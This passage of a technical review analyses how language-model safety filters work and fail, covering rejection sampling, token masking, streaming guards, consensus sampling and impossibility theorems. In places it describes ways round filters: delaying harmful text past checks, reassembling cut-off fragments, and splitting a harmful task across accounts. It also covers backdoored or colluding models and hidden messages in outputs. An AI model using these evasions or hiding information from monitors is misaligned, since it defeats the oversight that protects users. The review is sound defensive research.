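A service handles many prompts with different acceptance rates, so its overall rejection rate depends on whether it counts resampled answers. Suppose the filter accepts every answer to half the prompts and a quarter of the answers to the other half. If the system draws one answer to each prompt, the filter rejects 37.5% of them. If the system resamples until acceptance, a prompt in the first half takes one draw and a prompt in the second half takes four on average, three of which are rejected. The filter then rejects three in every five draws, or 60%, although neither the model nor the filter has changed.

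The policy also affects which prompts get answers. With resampling, half of the answers users see are to hard prompts, but with immediate refusal only a fifth are, because the system refuses most hard prompts.

Applying the formula for harm after filtering to an average harm rate can therefore produce a large error. Suppose 99 prompts in 100 never draw a harmful answer, and the hundredth is the prompt from the table above, with a harm rate of 90%. The average harm rate is 0.9%, for which the formula gives 0.0093% after filtering. But if the system resamples until acceptance, 8.4% of the people who send the hundredth prompt receive a harmful answer. That is 0.084% of all users, nine times the calculated figure. The formula would be correct for the average if the system replaced a rejected answer with an answer to some other prompt, but it resamples from the same prompt, where 90% of answers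 are harmful. If the system instead refuses as soon as an answer is rejected, 0.009% of requests receive a harmful answer, so the averaged formula happens to be about right.

Harm does cluster in this way, at least in one large test. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven models and used another model to judge the answers. About half the prompts came from collections of malicious requests, and 3.7% of the answers were harmful. If the risk had been the same for every prompt, about 23% of prompts would have drawn a harmful answer from at least one model. Only 8.5% did, and 18 prompts drew one from all seven models, which would almost never happen by chance.

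Harm rates also varied by model, from 1.5% for one Qwen model to 6.2% for one Gemma model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from any model, 159 drew one from exactly one model. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results do not show whether a prompt always draws a harmful response or does so only occasionally.

In von Neumann's method, the statistician chooses the proposal and finds M before drawing anything, whereas in a chat service the user's prompt determines the proposal p(y|x) after the operator has set up the filter. The harm, miss and false-alarm rates can all change with the prompt. Attackers look for prompts where the harm and miss rates are both high, and averages over ordinary traffic provide little information about those prompts. The proposal also changes whenever the developer updates the model, and training that rewards the model for passing the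 filter may change how often it produces harmful outputs that the filter misses.

A classifier can also depend too much on the prompt. In the extreme case, it gives every answer to a prompt the same chance of acceptance, which is no better than rejecting at random. Resampling would then use more computation without removing any harm.

Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found a strong tendency of this kind in their own classifier. They tested it on matched pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, and it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. This happened because 98% of the 144,721 unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could score well during training by judging the prompt alone. They trained it further on 106,043 answers designed around these mistakes, then averaged the weights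 of the old and new versions. The averaged classifier had 38% fewer false positives on six benchmarks.

### Blocking tokens and the exact distribution

Generating whole answers before checking them wastes computation when most of them fail. Masking avoids these rejected drafts by blocking forbidden tokens as the model writes, but it changes the distribution, as the earlier example of a forbidden word showed.

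To see the difference, let A(u) be the probability that the base model, having written the text u, goes on to complete an answer that the filter accepts. By Bayes' rule, the exact probability of the next token under q is

q(token|u) = p(token|u) × A(u + token) / A(u).

Suppose a model has two equally likely first tokens, and the filter accepts 10% of the answers that begin with one and 90% of those that begin with the other. Before the model writes anything, the probability A that the filter will accept its answer is 0.5, so rejection sampling gives the riskier token a probability of 0.5 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.10. If the program instead blocks only the offending tokens later in the answer, the riskier first token keeps its probability of 0.50.

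Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference between rejection sampling and masking with a ban on the word "malaria". Under rejection sampling, fewer sentences begin by saying that mosquitoes raise the risk of something, because such sentences often end in the banned word. Masking leaves those openings as common as before and puts a different word at the end. With masking, a similar ban on a dangerous step in a set of instructions could leave the model partway through the instructions, generating a substitute for that step.

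An exact token-by-token sampler would need the value of A(u) at every step. Kim and colleagues prove that no efficient sampler of this kind exists in general unless P = NP. Their proof uses a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution. The puzzle is a formula with true-or-false variables. The filter can quickly check whether the solution makes the formula true, and it accepts the text only if it does. The accepted distribution q therefore contains only solvable puzzles with correct solutions.

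Suppose an efficient token-by-token model had exactly this distribution. The probability it assigns to a puzzle as the opening text would be above zero if the puzzle had a solution and zero otherwise. Computing that probability would therefore be a fast way to decide whether any such puzzle is solvable. This problem is NP-complete, so P would equal NP.

Rejection sampling avoids the difficulty by checking only finished answers, but it can take a very long time. If a puzzle has 30 true-or-false variables and one solution, and the model guesses at random, about one try in a billion passes. The theorem shows that some combinations of model and filter are this hard, but not that safety filters are among them.

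Kim and colleagues' practical method, GUARD, trains the model to approximate q and then rejects any outputs that still fail. In one experiment, Gemma-2B generated 30-token texts that were required to contain the word "amazing". Training raised the acceptance rate from about 0.23% to 41.6%, roughly a 180-fold increase. In another, the task was to continue a story from a negative opening to a happy ending, and training raised the acceptance rate from 0.5% to 30.6%.

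Every text that GUARD returns passes the filter, but the distribution is only close to q. When the filter required the word "amazing", the KL divergence from q was 0.63, compared with 6.06 for a sampler that forced the word in as the last token if it had not yet appeared. Asking for the word in the prompt also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts became less varied and the word tended to appear near the beginning.

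The story experiment is closer to safety filtering because its filter was a classifier with a threshold. A story passed if its last sentence scored above 0.98 for positive emotion. GUARD therefore guarantees only that the score exceeds the threshold, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it can still return bad outputs when the filter misjudges them.

### Keeping the distribution exact with fewer draws

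*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes CARS, a method that needs fewer draws and leaves q unchanged. It works when a program can quickly check whether an unfinished text can still become valid, as it can for the grammar of a programming language.

CARS starts with ordinary draws from the model. At every position in each draw, it records all the next tokens that would have made the text invalid, including ones the model didn't choose. It stores these invalid continuations in a tree and subtracts their probability from every earlier step that leads to them. It then draws again from the adjusted model, and still rejects any finished text that is invalid.

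CARS keeps an upper estimate of A(u) for each opening. The estimate starts at 1 and falls towards the true value as CARS finds more openings that cannot lead to an accepted text. In the example with two first tokens, the probability of the riskier one starts at 0.50 and moves towards 0.10. Masking never makes this correction to earlier tokens. The distribution stays exact because CARS removes only texts that the filter would have rejected and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor.

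A sampler can rule out much more invalid text after a failure if it also records the dead ends that the model did not choose. In a small example from Parys and colleagues, the grammar allows sums of zeros and ones, such as 1+0+1, and the model writes the invalid text "0++". An older adaptive method records only this failure, which removes about 9% of the total probability. CARS also records that no sum can start with a plus sign or have two digits in a row, and removes more than 60%.

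CARS was tested on three practical tasks, including fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs to exercise as much of its code as possible. CARS needed 440 draws to produce 100 valid XML files, while plain rejection sampling failed to produce 100 within 2,000 draws. The fuzzer reached about 7,985 lines of code when it started from the CARS files, compared with 7,115 from files made by masking. Another task was writing the chemical formulas of molecules, where CARS needed an average of 183 draws to produce 100 valid molecules, compared with 793 for rejection sampling.

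In the third task, the model turned 1,034 questions into database queries. The queries gave the right result 57.8% of the time with CARS, 57.6% with plain rejection sampling, and 52.5% with masking. Plain rejection sampling took nearly twice as many draws as CARS. Masking's lower score is evidence that distorting the distribution can reduce the quality of the outputs even when every output is valid.

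It is less clear that CARS would help a safety filter. Once an answer contains dangerous instructions, nothing the model adds can make it safe, so CARS could rule out every answer that begins the same way. But before that point, almost any text can still lead to a harmless answer. Parys and colleagues report that CARS works poorly when invalid outputs are spread over many unlikely continuations with no shared beginning. Harmful answers in ordinary prose probably fit that description, since rejecting one long answer removes very little of the total probability of harmful answers.

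### Blocking tokens by predicted safety

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a prediction, instead of a list of forbidden tokens, to decide which tokens to block. Its value function V(u) is the probability that the base model will finish with a safe answer after writing u, so it is A(u) with "safe" in place of "accepted". At each step, the method blocks any token that would bring V below a threshold c and keeps the relative odds of the others.

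This makes the distribution closer to the base model's at each step, but it still isn't q. Suppose the two first tokens each have probability 0.50 and lead to safe answers 10% and 90% of the time. With a threshold of c = 0.05, the riskier token keeps its probability of 0.50, and with c = 0.2 it gets zero. No threshold gives it the 0.10 that rejection sampling would. Blocking it also removes the 10% of its continuations that are safe.

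In return, the method limits how many safe answers the filter disrupts. If p is the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely, then among its safe answers to that prompt, the share in which V ever falls below c is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

The proof tracks the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, as the model writes. They start at (1 − p)/p. Among answers that turn out safe, the expected next value of the odds equals their current value at every step. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 1/L chance of ever reaching L times its starting value. For p = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the odds start at 1 to 9 and would have to reach 7 to 3, 21 times as high. The filter therefore disrupts at most 1/21, or 4.8%, of safe answers.

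If V is exact and some token always passes, the method also guarantees that the chance of a safe answer never falls below c. Raising c strengthens this guarantee but loosens the limit on how many safe answers the filter disrupts. When c is larger than p, that limit exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the filter. For example, if the base model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time, guaranteeing 99% safety leaves no useful limit on disrupted answers.

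V is unknown in practice, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a small neural network that reads the base model's internal activations. To restore the limit, they take a set of safe answers, record the lowest estimate in each, and choose a threshold that only a chosen share α of these answers would cross. On average, the filter then disrupts at most α of new safe answers, however poor the estimate is. The guarantee requires new prompts to resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker's prompts may not. It also covers only false alarms, so a filter with a poor estimate can stay within the limit and still miss a lot of harm.

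The experiments used three models and three sets of prompts. Part of the results compares the method with controlled decoding, which raises the probability of safer tokens gradually and has no cutoff:

| Prompts | Harmless answers, base model | Controlled decoding | Value-filtered decoding | Safe answers it may disrupt (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |
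| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |

The standard errors for the two methods are about two to three percentage points. The last column shows that the gains came at settings that allow a lot of interference, and Einbinder and colleagues report that the actual rate of disruption closely followed the chosen α. A disrupted answer may differ from the base model's by only a few words, and across their experiments overall, the answers stayed closer to the base model's than those of competing methods did.

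Between 6.5% and 7.5% of answers were still harmful, so the method reweighted harmful outputs and did not truncate them. One reason is that the program draws a fixed number of candidate tokens at each step and, if they all fall below the threshold, uses the one with the highest estimate. The true rate of harm may be higher than measured, because the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, provided the safety labels for training the estimator and judged the final answers.

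### Stopping an answer partway

Most chat services show an answer as the model writes it. A filter that waits for the whole answer would prevent this, so streaming filters score the text after each token and stop the answer when the score is too high. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a classifier that labels each new token as safe, unsafe or controversial.

In rejection sampling, the user never sees a rejected draw. When a streaming filter stops an answer, the part already shown stays on the user's screen. To draw again, the system would have to remove that text.

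An unfinished text is also harder to classify. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which might continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. They point out that a streaming filter, unlike a filter for finished answers, may stop an answer that would have stayed safe, or stop a harmful one only after the user has read the harmful part.

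Repeated scoring increases false alarms. If each check had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, the filter would wrongly stop about 5% of harmless 500-token answers. Developers reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence. Lenin and colleagues stop an answer if one token has a probability of harm of at least 0.975, or if two consecutive tokens each have a probability of at least 0.70. They avoided rules that require a long run of high scores, since such rules cannot stop a very short harmful answer.

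Some filters try to stop an answer before the harm appears. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, a classifier trained to forecast harm from an unfinished answer. For each opening in the training data, the researchers had four language models write four continuations each, scored all 16 with an existing safety classifier, and used the average score as the training target. The forecast is high after "To build a bomb, first you must", although the text contains no instructions yet.

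Rejection sampling judges each answer on its own content, whereas a filter that forecasts harm judges an opening by how it is likely to continue. If 70% of an opening's continuations are harmful and the filter stops the model there, it also blocks the harmless 30%. Waiting for harm to appear would preserve those answers but expose users to some of the harmful text.

On 813 unsafe answers, the largest version of StreamGuard stopped 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. The strict version of Qwen3Guard's streaming classifier, at the same size, stopped 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. "On time" means before the end of the first harmful sentence, so a user could have read most of that sentence. In 91% of the examples, the first harmful sentence was the first sentence of the answer, so the test provides only weak evidence about answers that turn harmful later.

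Judging an answer as it streams need not be much less accurate than judging it once finished. Lenin and colleagues' streaming filter had an average F1 score of 83.6 on six benchmarks, about the same as the strongest filters that read the whole answer. F1 combines the share of harmful answers that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. But an alarm at the last token still counts as a success, even though the user has seen the whole answer by then.

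Mishra and colleagues also found that much of the evidence of harm appears early in an answer. They scored five classifiers on how well they separated rare harmful answers from harmless ones. Given the first 30% of an answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-text performance. The researchers did not run a complete system that stops answers, so they could not report how much harmful text such a system would show.

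A real system could not identify the 30% point, since it cannot predict how long an answer will be. It could hold back a fixed number of tokens until the first check, which would cause a short delay. Mishra and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the checks could ask for a harmless introduction or delay the harmful part until after a check.

The user can also ask again after the filter stops an answer. Each attempt may show a different fragment before the filter stops it, and together the fragments could contain most of an answer that the filter would never have allowed in full.

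### Harm that no single answer contains

The acceptance function takes one prompt and one answer, so even a filter with a miss rate of zero, which truncates every individually harmful answer, can let through a set of answers that is harmful as a whole. Someone planning an attack might divide the work into ten questions about chemistry, equipment and transport, each with a harmless answer that a student might need.

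An imperfect filter that blocks some of the ten parts may also protect less than it seems to. Suppose it accepts half the answers to each question. If the user asks each question once, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If the user asks each question up to ten times, the chance of getting a given answer is 1 − 0.5^10, and the chance of getting all ten is about 99%.

Kalai and colleagues caution that their limits on risk and on leaked information apply to each prompt separately, so leaks from repeated requests can add up. For instance, a limit of one bit per answer could still allow a thousand answers to reveal a thousand bits of a secret.

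Giving the classifier the whole conversation helps when the parts come one after another, because the prompt x can include everything said so far. A user can get around this check by starting new conversations or using several accounts. The operator would then have to connect requests across conversations, which a rule that accepts or rejects one answer at a time cannot do.

Some harms also have no attacker. Kalai and colleagues note that defining safety by a set of unsafe outputs leaves out harms to society as a whole. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications, and the model turns down qualified women twice as often as equally qualified men. A classifier that checks each decision separately might pass them all, and the discrimination would show up only when many decisions were compared.

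## Filters with mathematical guarantees, and limits on what inspection can detect

A safety classifier estimates how harmful an answer is, and its mistakes reach the user. Some acceptance rules don't estimate harm. They compare the probabilities that two or more language models give to the same answer, and a short proof shows that this limits how often certain answers can appear. In a few cases the limit is zero, which is truncation. More often it is a cap, an upper limit on a probability that holds for every prompt. Other methods use a harm score and limit only an average over many prompts, so a single prompt could still draw a harmful answer almost every time.

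### Copyright and the model that never saw the work

The idea of comparing probabilities comes from copyright law. In the United States, someone who sues for infringement must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. If two poets independently write the same poem, neither has infringed.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this test into a condition on probabilities. For each copyrighted work C in the training data, they consider a "safe" model that trained without C. It could still produce C, but only by accident. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every answer y and every work C,

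p(y|x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y|x).

Summing this inequality over any set of answers gives the same inequality for the whole set. For example, if the safe model has a probability of 2^−200 of producing an answer substantially similar to C, and k = 20, then the probability under p is at most 2^−180. The proof works for every set, so nobody has to define "substantially similar" before building the filter.

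Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each. One of the two models is therefore trained without C. Their filter draws an answer from the ordinary model p and rejects it if its probability under p is more than 2^k times its probability under at least one of the half-trained models. Redrawing until an answer passes raises the cap on this ratio from 2^k to 2^k/Z, where Z is the acceptance rate. An acceptance rate of 50% adds one to k.

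One demonstration used a standard set of small images with many copies of two pictures added. The ordinary model reproduced both pictures, while each model trained on half the data reproduced only the picture in its half. The filter could therefore protect both pictures, even though each of the three models had memorized at least one.

Near access-freeness resembles differential privacy, which requires training to produce nearly the same model whether or not the data include any particular item, but it restricts only the model's outputs. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model whose weights encoded the entire training set would completely violate differential privacy, yet might not violate copyright if it never produced anything similar to the protected works. Similarly, an output filter can block instructions for building a weapon without removing that information from the model's weights.

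The guarantee is a cap relative to the safe model, so it allows whatever the safe model would do. If the prompt contains the full text of C and asks the model to print it, the safe model would comply too, so the cap permits the copy. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. The definition protects against a single prompt that does not depend on the training data, but it gives no guarantee for multiple prompts or for one prompt built from a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect.

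Each answer gets its own allowance of k, which is a problem when a user can send many prompts. Suppose k = 20, and the safe model has a probability of 2^−20 of generating the next few words of a novel. The cap on p for those words is then 1, which is no restriction. A user who asked for a few words at a time could get the whole novel without any answer exceeding its cap.

### A guide model that never sees the prompt

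*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to chatbots that should stay on one topic, such as a health service's chatbot, which should not help with tax fraud. Its algorithm, VALID, uses a capable general model L and a small guide model G. The guide learns only from text on the permitted topic, so it gives other text a very low probability. It also does not receive the user's prompt, so no jailbreak can change the probabilities it assigns.

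VALID draws an answer y of N tokens from L and accepts it if

log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN,

where the operator chooses k. If T tries all fail, it declines to answer. The complete system M then satisfies, for every prompt x,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The proof starts with a single try, in which the system can output y only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and does so with probability L(y|x). With T tries, the probability is at most T times as high, so it is at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This bound does not depend on the prompt x, so it holds even for a prompt that an attacker designed with full knowledge of L.

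For an answer of 50 tokens, with k = 3 and T = 1, the bound is 2^150 × G(y). If the guide gives each token a probability of 2^−5, then G(y) = 2^−250 and the bound is 2^−100. If the guide gives each token a probability of 2^−2, then G(y) = 2^−100 and the bound is 2^50. No probability can exceed 1, so VALID guarantees nothing in the second case, which is appropriate for an answer on the permitted topic.

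For any one prompt, the rule is a yes-or-no filter. It truncates the first of these answers at prompts where L assigns it a probability above 2^−100 and accepts it where the probability is lower. Across all possible prompts, this caps the probability of that exact string of tokens at 2^−100.

### Capping each answer without capping the set

Capping the probability of each string does little to limit the total probability of a large set of strings. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt to which L gives only off-topic answers. At each of 50 positions, L chooses with equal probability among five suitable words, and the guide gives each of these words a probability of 2^−5. Every possible answer then has a probability of 5^−50 under L, or about 2^−116. This is below the cap of 2^−100, so VALID accepts every answer, and the user receives only off-topic ones.

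Adding up the bounds for all forbidden 50-token answers gives a limit of 2^150 times the guide's total probability of producing any of them. This limit is useful only if the guide is almost incapable of producing forbidden text. In the copyright version, the factor is 2^k for the whole answer, regardless of length, so the limit on a set of answers can be strong.

Emde and colleagues let the threshold grow with length because a fixed threshold that suited short answers would reject nearly all long ones. If L gives each on-topic token twice the guide's probability, the ratio of L's probability to the guide's is 2 for a one-token answer but 2^50 for a fifty-token answer.

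They acknowledge that nobody can add up the bounds in practice, because the forbidden set is exponentially large and hard to describe. Instead, they report the largest bound over a finite collection of off-topic texts and call it a domain certificate. For a service that receives ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year, they suggest a certificate of about 10^−9. That is about 315 million requests a year, so any one text in the collection would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But for a collection of a thousand texts, the certificate would allow up to about 315 appearances a year in total, and it doesn't cover texts outside the collection.

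The experiments used three topics: Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The guides were models with 34 million to 184 million parameters. When Emde and colleagues set k so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, at least 95% of the off-topic texts for each topic had a bound below 10^−10. When used to classify existing medical and non-medical texts, the rule performed best at k = 5.35, where it rejected 99% of the non-medical texts and 1% of the medical ones.

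Stronger certificates reduced the medical model's accuracy more. Without the filter, the model scored 73.4% on a standard test of medical questions. With the filter, a question counted as correct only if the model chose the right option and the filter accepted a full written answer. The score fell to 66.7% with a certificate of 10^−5 and to 47.7% with 10^−10.

VALID restricts topics, and a harmful answer can be on topic. Emde and colleagues expect that the guide usually can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical guide might accept "take these two drugs together" as readily as "do not take these two drugs together". Because the guide ignores the prompt, it can also accept an answer that fits a different question. For example, a tax chatbot could give the answer "once a year", which is suitable for a question about tax returns, to someone who asks how often to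 shower.

### Consensus among several models

VALID depends on one trustworthy guide. The consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues needs several models, some of which are safe, but the operator doesn't have to know which. Suppose the operator assumes that at least s of the models are safe. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each model gives to y.
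3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all of them.
4. If the answer fails, go back to step 1. After R failures, abstain.

With three models and s = 2, an answer with a probability of 0.1 under all three always passes. An answer with probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.3 passes about 1.5% of the time, because the average of the two smallest (0.0015) is about 1.5% of the average of all three (0.101).

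The proof that this limits risk starts with the chance of drawing y on one try, which is the average of all the models' probabilities for it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities, which is the chance of returning y on that try. Summing this over all harmful answers gives the chance of returning a harmful one. For each answer, the s smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities from any fixed group of s models, including the s safest. The chance of returning a harmful answer is therefore at most the average risk of the s safest models on one try, and at most R times that average over up to R tries.

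If two of three models each have a one-in-a-million risk of answering a given prompt harmfully and the third always does, ten tries give a risk of at most one in 100,000. The guarantee limits the total probability of harmful answers, for every prompt and every definition of harm. The method truncates only answers to which at least s models give a probability of exactly zero. It also requires the operator to know each model's true probability for any answer, which users of commercial models often cannot obtain.

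With R tries, the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, and Z can be tiny if the safe models rarely give the same answers. Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap between two models by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each answer and summing over all answers. The overlap ranges from 0 for models with no answers in common to 1 for identical models. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for ten tries and 1.5% for forty. However, forty tries also allow four times as much risk as ten.

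For long answers, the overlap between ordinary language models may be exponentially small, because two models can give equally good advice and almost never word it the same way. Overlap is much easier to get for short, restricted outputs such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

Consensus sampling also fails if the harm is common to all the models. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model during training, than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more models than the operator already treats as untrustworthy. But some jailbreaks work on many companies' models, and if every model gives a harmful answer to a prompt, the consensus will be harmful.

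*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) responds with a version that never abstains, called Reliable Consensus Sampling. If all R tries fail, it looks again at the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance and returns one of them. The risk is then at most

R × μ + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ is the chance that the fallback answer is harmful. The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. This is true if Z is reasonably large. If Z is one in a million and R is ten, however, the system uses the fallback 99.999% of the time, and its risk is close to ρ, which the proof doesn't limit. The new version therefore gives up most of the guarantee in the cases where the original would have abstained.

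The paper also criticizes consensus sampling as vulnerable to collusion. Unsafe models can assign very low probability to safe answers, which makes the algorithm less likely to accept them. This can cause more abstentions and raise the share of harmful answers among those the user sees. The original cap still holds whatever the unsafe models do.

### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

An operator can use mathematics to choose the threshold for an ordinary harm score, but not to establish how good the score is. The operator sets the threshold using a calibration set of example prompts and answers, then proves a guarantee about the next answer. The proof requires the new example to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the examples is equally likely. Independent draws from the same stream of users meet this condition, but a new attack usually does not.

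*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) chooses thresholds for several scores in order of priority, each with its own budget. With a single score, suppose each refusal counts as 1, the budget is 0.10, and there are 99 calibration answers. The method adds one refusal for the unknown new answer and picks the strictest threshold that keeps the total to at most 10 out of 100, so it refuses at most nine of the 99. Since the new answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, the chance that the filter refuses it is at most 10%.

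This guarantee limits how much the filter intervenes on average, not how much harm gets through. If 30% of answers were harmful and the filter refused at most 10% of all answers, at least 20% of all answers would be harmful ones that got through. MultiRisk uses nearly all of its intervention budget, and the unused part shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of calibration examples. But the score determines whether the filter intervenes on the harmful answers.

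Joshi and colleagues used three scores in their experiment. Two were averages of probabilities from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. One of these covered violent crime, weapons and self-harm, and the other covered non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. The third score measured how uncertain the model was about its own text. If any score was too high, the system replaced the answer with an apology. The budgets limited how unhelpful these apologies were, as measured by a reward model. With 500 calibration answers and 500 test answers, average unhelpfulness stayed close to the budgets. A simpler version of the method, without a guarantee, did about equally well.

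The same mathematics could limit harm directly. People would have to label the calibration answers, and the loss would be 1 whenever the filter let a harmful answer through. The guarantee would limit average harm, as those people judged it, over prompts like the ones in the calibration set, but it would not limit harm for each prompt.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) limits a measure of harm, but that measure comes from the filter itself. The system checks an answer after each claim, roughly a sentence. If a guardrail model flags the claim, the system deletes it and writes another. The paper defines the risk of an answer as 1 minus the guardrail's probability that the answer is safe.

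The formulas use a calibration set to give an upper limit on this risk that holds with a chosen level of confidence. For example, if 500 answers have an average risk score of 5%, the limit is about 7.5% with 95% confidence. The proof covers only the average score, although the theorem's wording suggests that each new answer will probably score below the limit.

The larger weakness is that the same guardrail filters the outputs and scores their risk, so the harmful text it misses adds nothing to the measured risk. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the guardrail's quality, and that new kinds of queries or attacks could make the system less safe than the certificate implies. Their tests included attack strings that an optimizer had tuned against the model. In the main comparison, their system had the lowest risk scores of the six methods and took about 7 seconds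 per prompt, compared with over 40 seconds for choosing the safest of ten answers.

Writing an answer claim by claim does not in general give the same distribution as rejecting whole answers, although Kang and colleagues also state a theorem that it does. Rejecting whole answers makes risky openings rarer, but rewriting only the latest claim does not, and neither does token blocking. The theorem's proof does not account for each round of rewriting dividing by its own acceptance rate, which can differ between openings.

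### Votes from several checkers

Another way to reduce misses is to combine several judgments of the same answer. Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, have several identical copies of a language model vote on each answer. Their votes can differ because each copy samples its reasoning at random. If enough votes are against the answer, the system draws a new one.

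The test used a customer service chatbot instructed to keep a password secret and a prompt that often made it reveal information about the password, which counted as harm. In a sample of 50 answers to this prompt, 11 were harmful. A single checker approved harmful answers 18.4% of the time and harmless ones 95.3% of the time.

Assume that six checkers vote independently and that each approves a bad answer with a probability of 18.4%. If four disapprovals reject an answer, a bad answer needs at least three approvals to pass, which happens 8% of the time. Good answers almost always pass. With this miss rate, the formula for harm after filtering gives a harm rate of 2.2%, down from 22%.

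Some bad answers fool more checkers than others, and these are the ones that pass, so it is too optimistic to assume that every bad answer is equally easy to catch. Watts and Sokol therefore made a second estimate, using a separate approval rate for each of the 50 sample answers, and predicted that 4.2% of accepted answers would be bad. When they ran the system until it had accepted 1,000 answers, 32 of those (3.2%) were bad. It also rejected 137 answers, only one of them wrongly.

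They extrapolate that more checkers could reduce failures to one in a trillion, at 41 times the cost of having no checkers under the first estimate and about 160 times under the second. The extrapolation relies on 11 bad answers. If one bad answer in a hundred looked exactly like a good one to the checkers, a sample of 11 bad answers would contain none of these about 90% of the time. But the checkers could not reject such answers more often than good ones, regardless of their number or voting rule, so the harm rate would never fall below about 0.28%.

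Voting removes the randomness in each checker's opinion, but it can't correct a mistake that all the checkers share. Watts and Sokol's guarantee is therefore an estimate of the average failure rate on one prompt, not an upper limit on it. Their system reweights harmful answers, and it could approach truncation only if the checkers were more likely to disapprove of each bad answer than of a good one.

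### Harm that inspection cannot detect

The classifiers and checkers described so far could in principle improve, but some harms may be undetectable however good the filter is, because no one with a realistic amount of computing time could find them in the output. Kalai and colleagues give two examples. A long computer program can contain a deliberate security flaw that is impossible to spot by inspection. A picture of a horse in a meadow can carry someone's credit card number in a code that only the intended recipient can read.

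Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for every language model M that produces no harmful outputs, there is another model M′ that takes about as long to run and whose outputs are harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can distinguish the outputs of M′ from those of M.

The theorem depends on three conditions:

- The standard of harm is a function that gives each output a score, with zero for harmless ones. It represents the output's real consequences. Neither the model nor the filter can consult it while the system is running, although both may have learned from examples of harmful and harmless outputs.
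- The filter sees the prompt and the answer, and is efficient in the sense that its running time grows at most as a polynomial of the model's. It may run for longer than the model does.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a set, large amount of computation. Cryptographers widely believe that they exist, but have not proved it.

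A filter that cannot distinguish the two models must accept the harmful answers of M′ about as often as the harmless answers of M, so it does no better than rejecting answers at random. It could truncate the harmful answers only by rejecting every answer.

Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe, and that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. Their theorem supports a narrower claim, that for some model and some standard of harm, every efficient filter fails. It doesn't show that any existing model behaves like M′ or that ordinary harms are hard to recognize. They also note that building an output filter is trivial where harm is easy to recognize. Instructions for a weapon have to be readable to be useful, so a filter can usually read them too. The result matters more for a model that might hide something on purpose, and for answers whose effects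 nobody can foresee, such as a complicated business plan that excludes certain customers without saying so.

A companion theorem shows that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably detect the prompts that lead to harmful answers. The theorem about outputs also covers filters that run longer than the model, unless the extra time is enormous.

The theorem covers filters that examine the prompt and the answer. Consensus sampling also uses the probabilities that other models give to the same answer. A model that has hidden a card number in a picture gives that exact picture a much higher probability than an honest model would, even though the picture looks normal, so the cap on risk also applies to hidden messages. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the unsafe models can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information per answer, which is two bits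 when R = 3, because they can only choose one of R answers from the safe models, or none.

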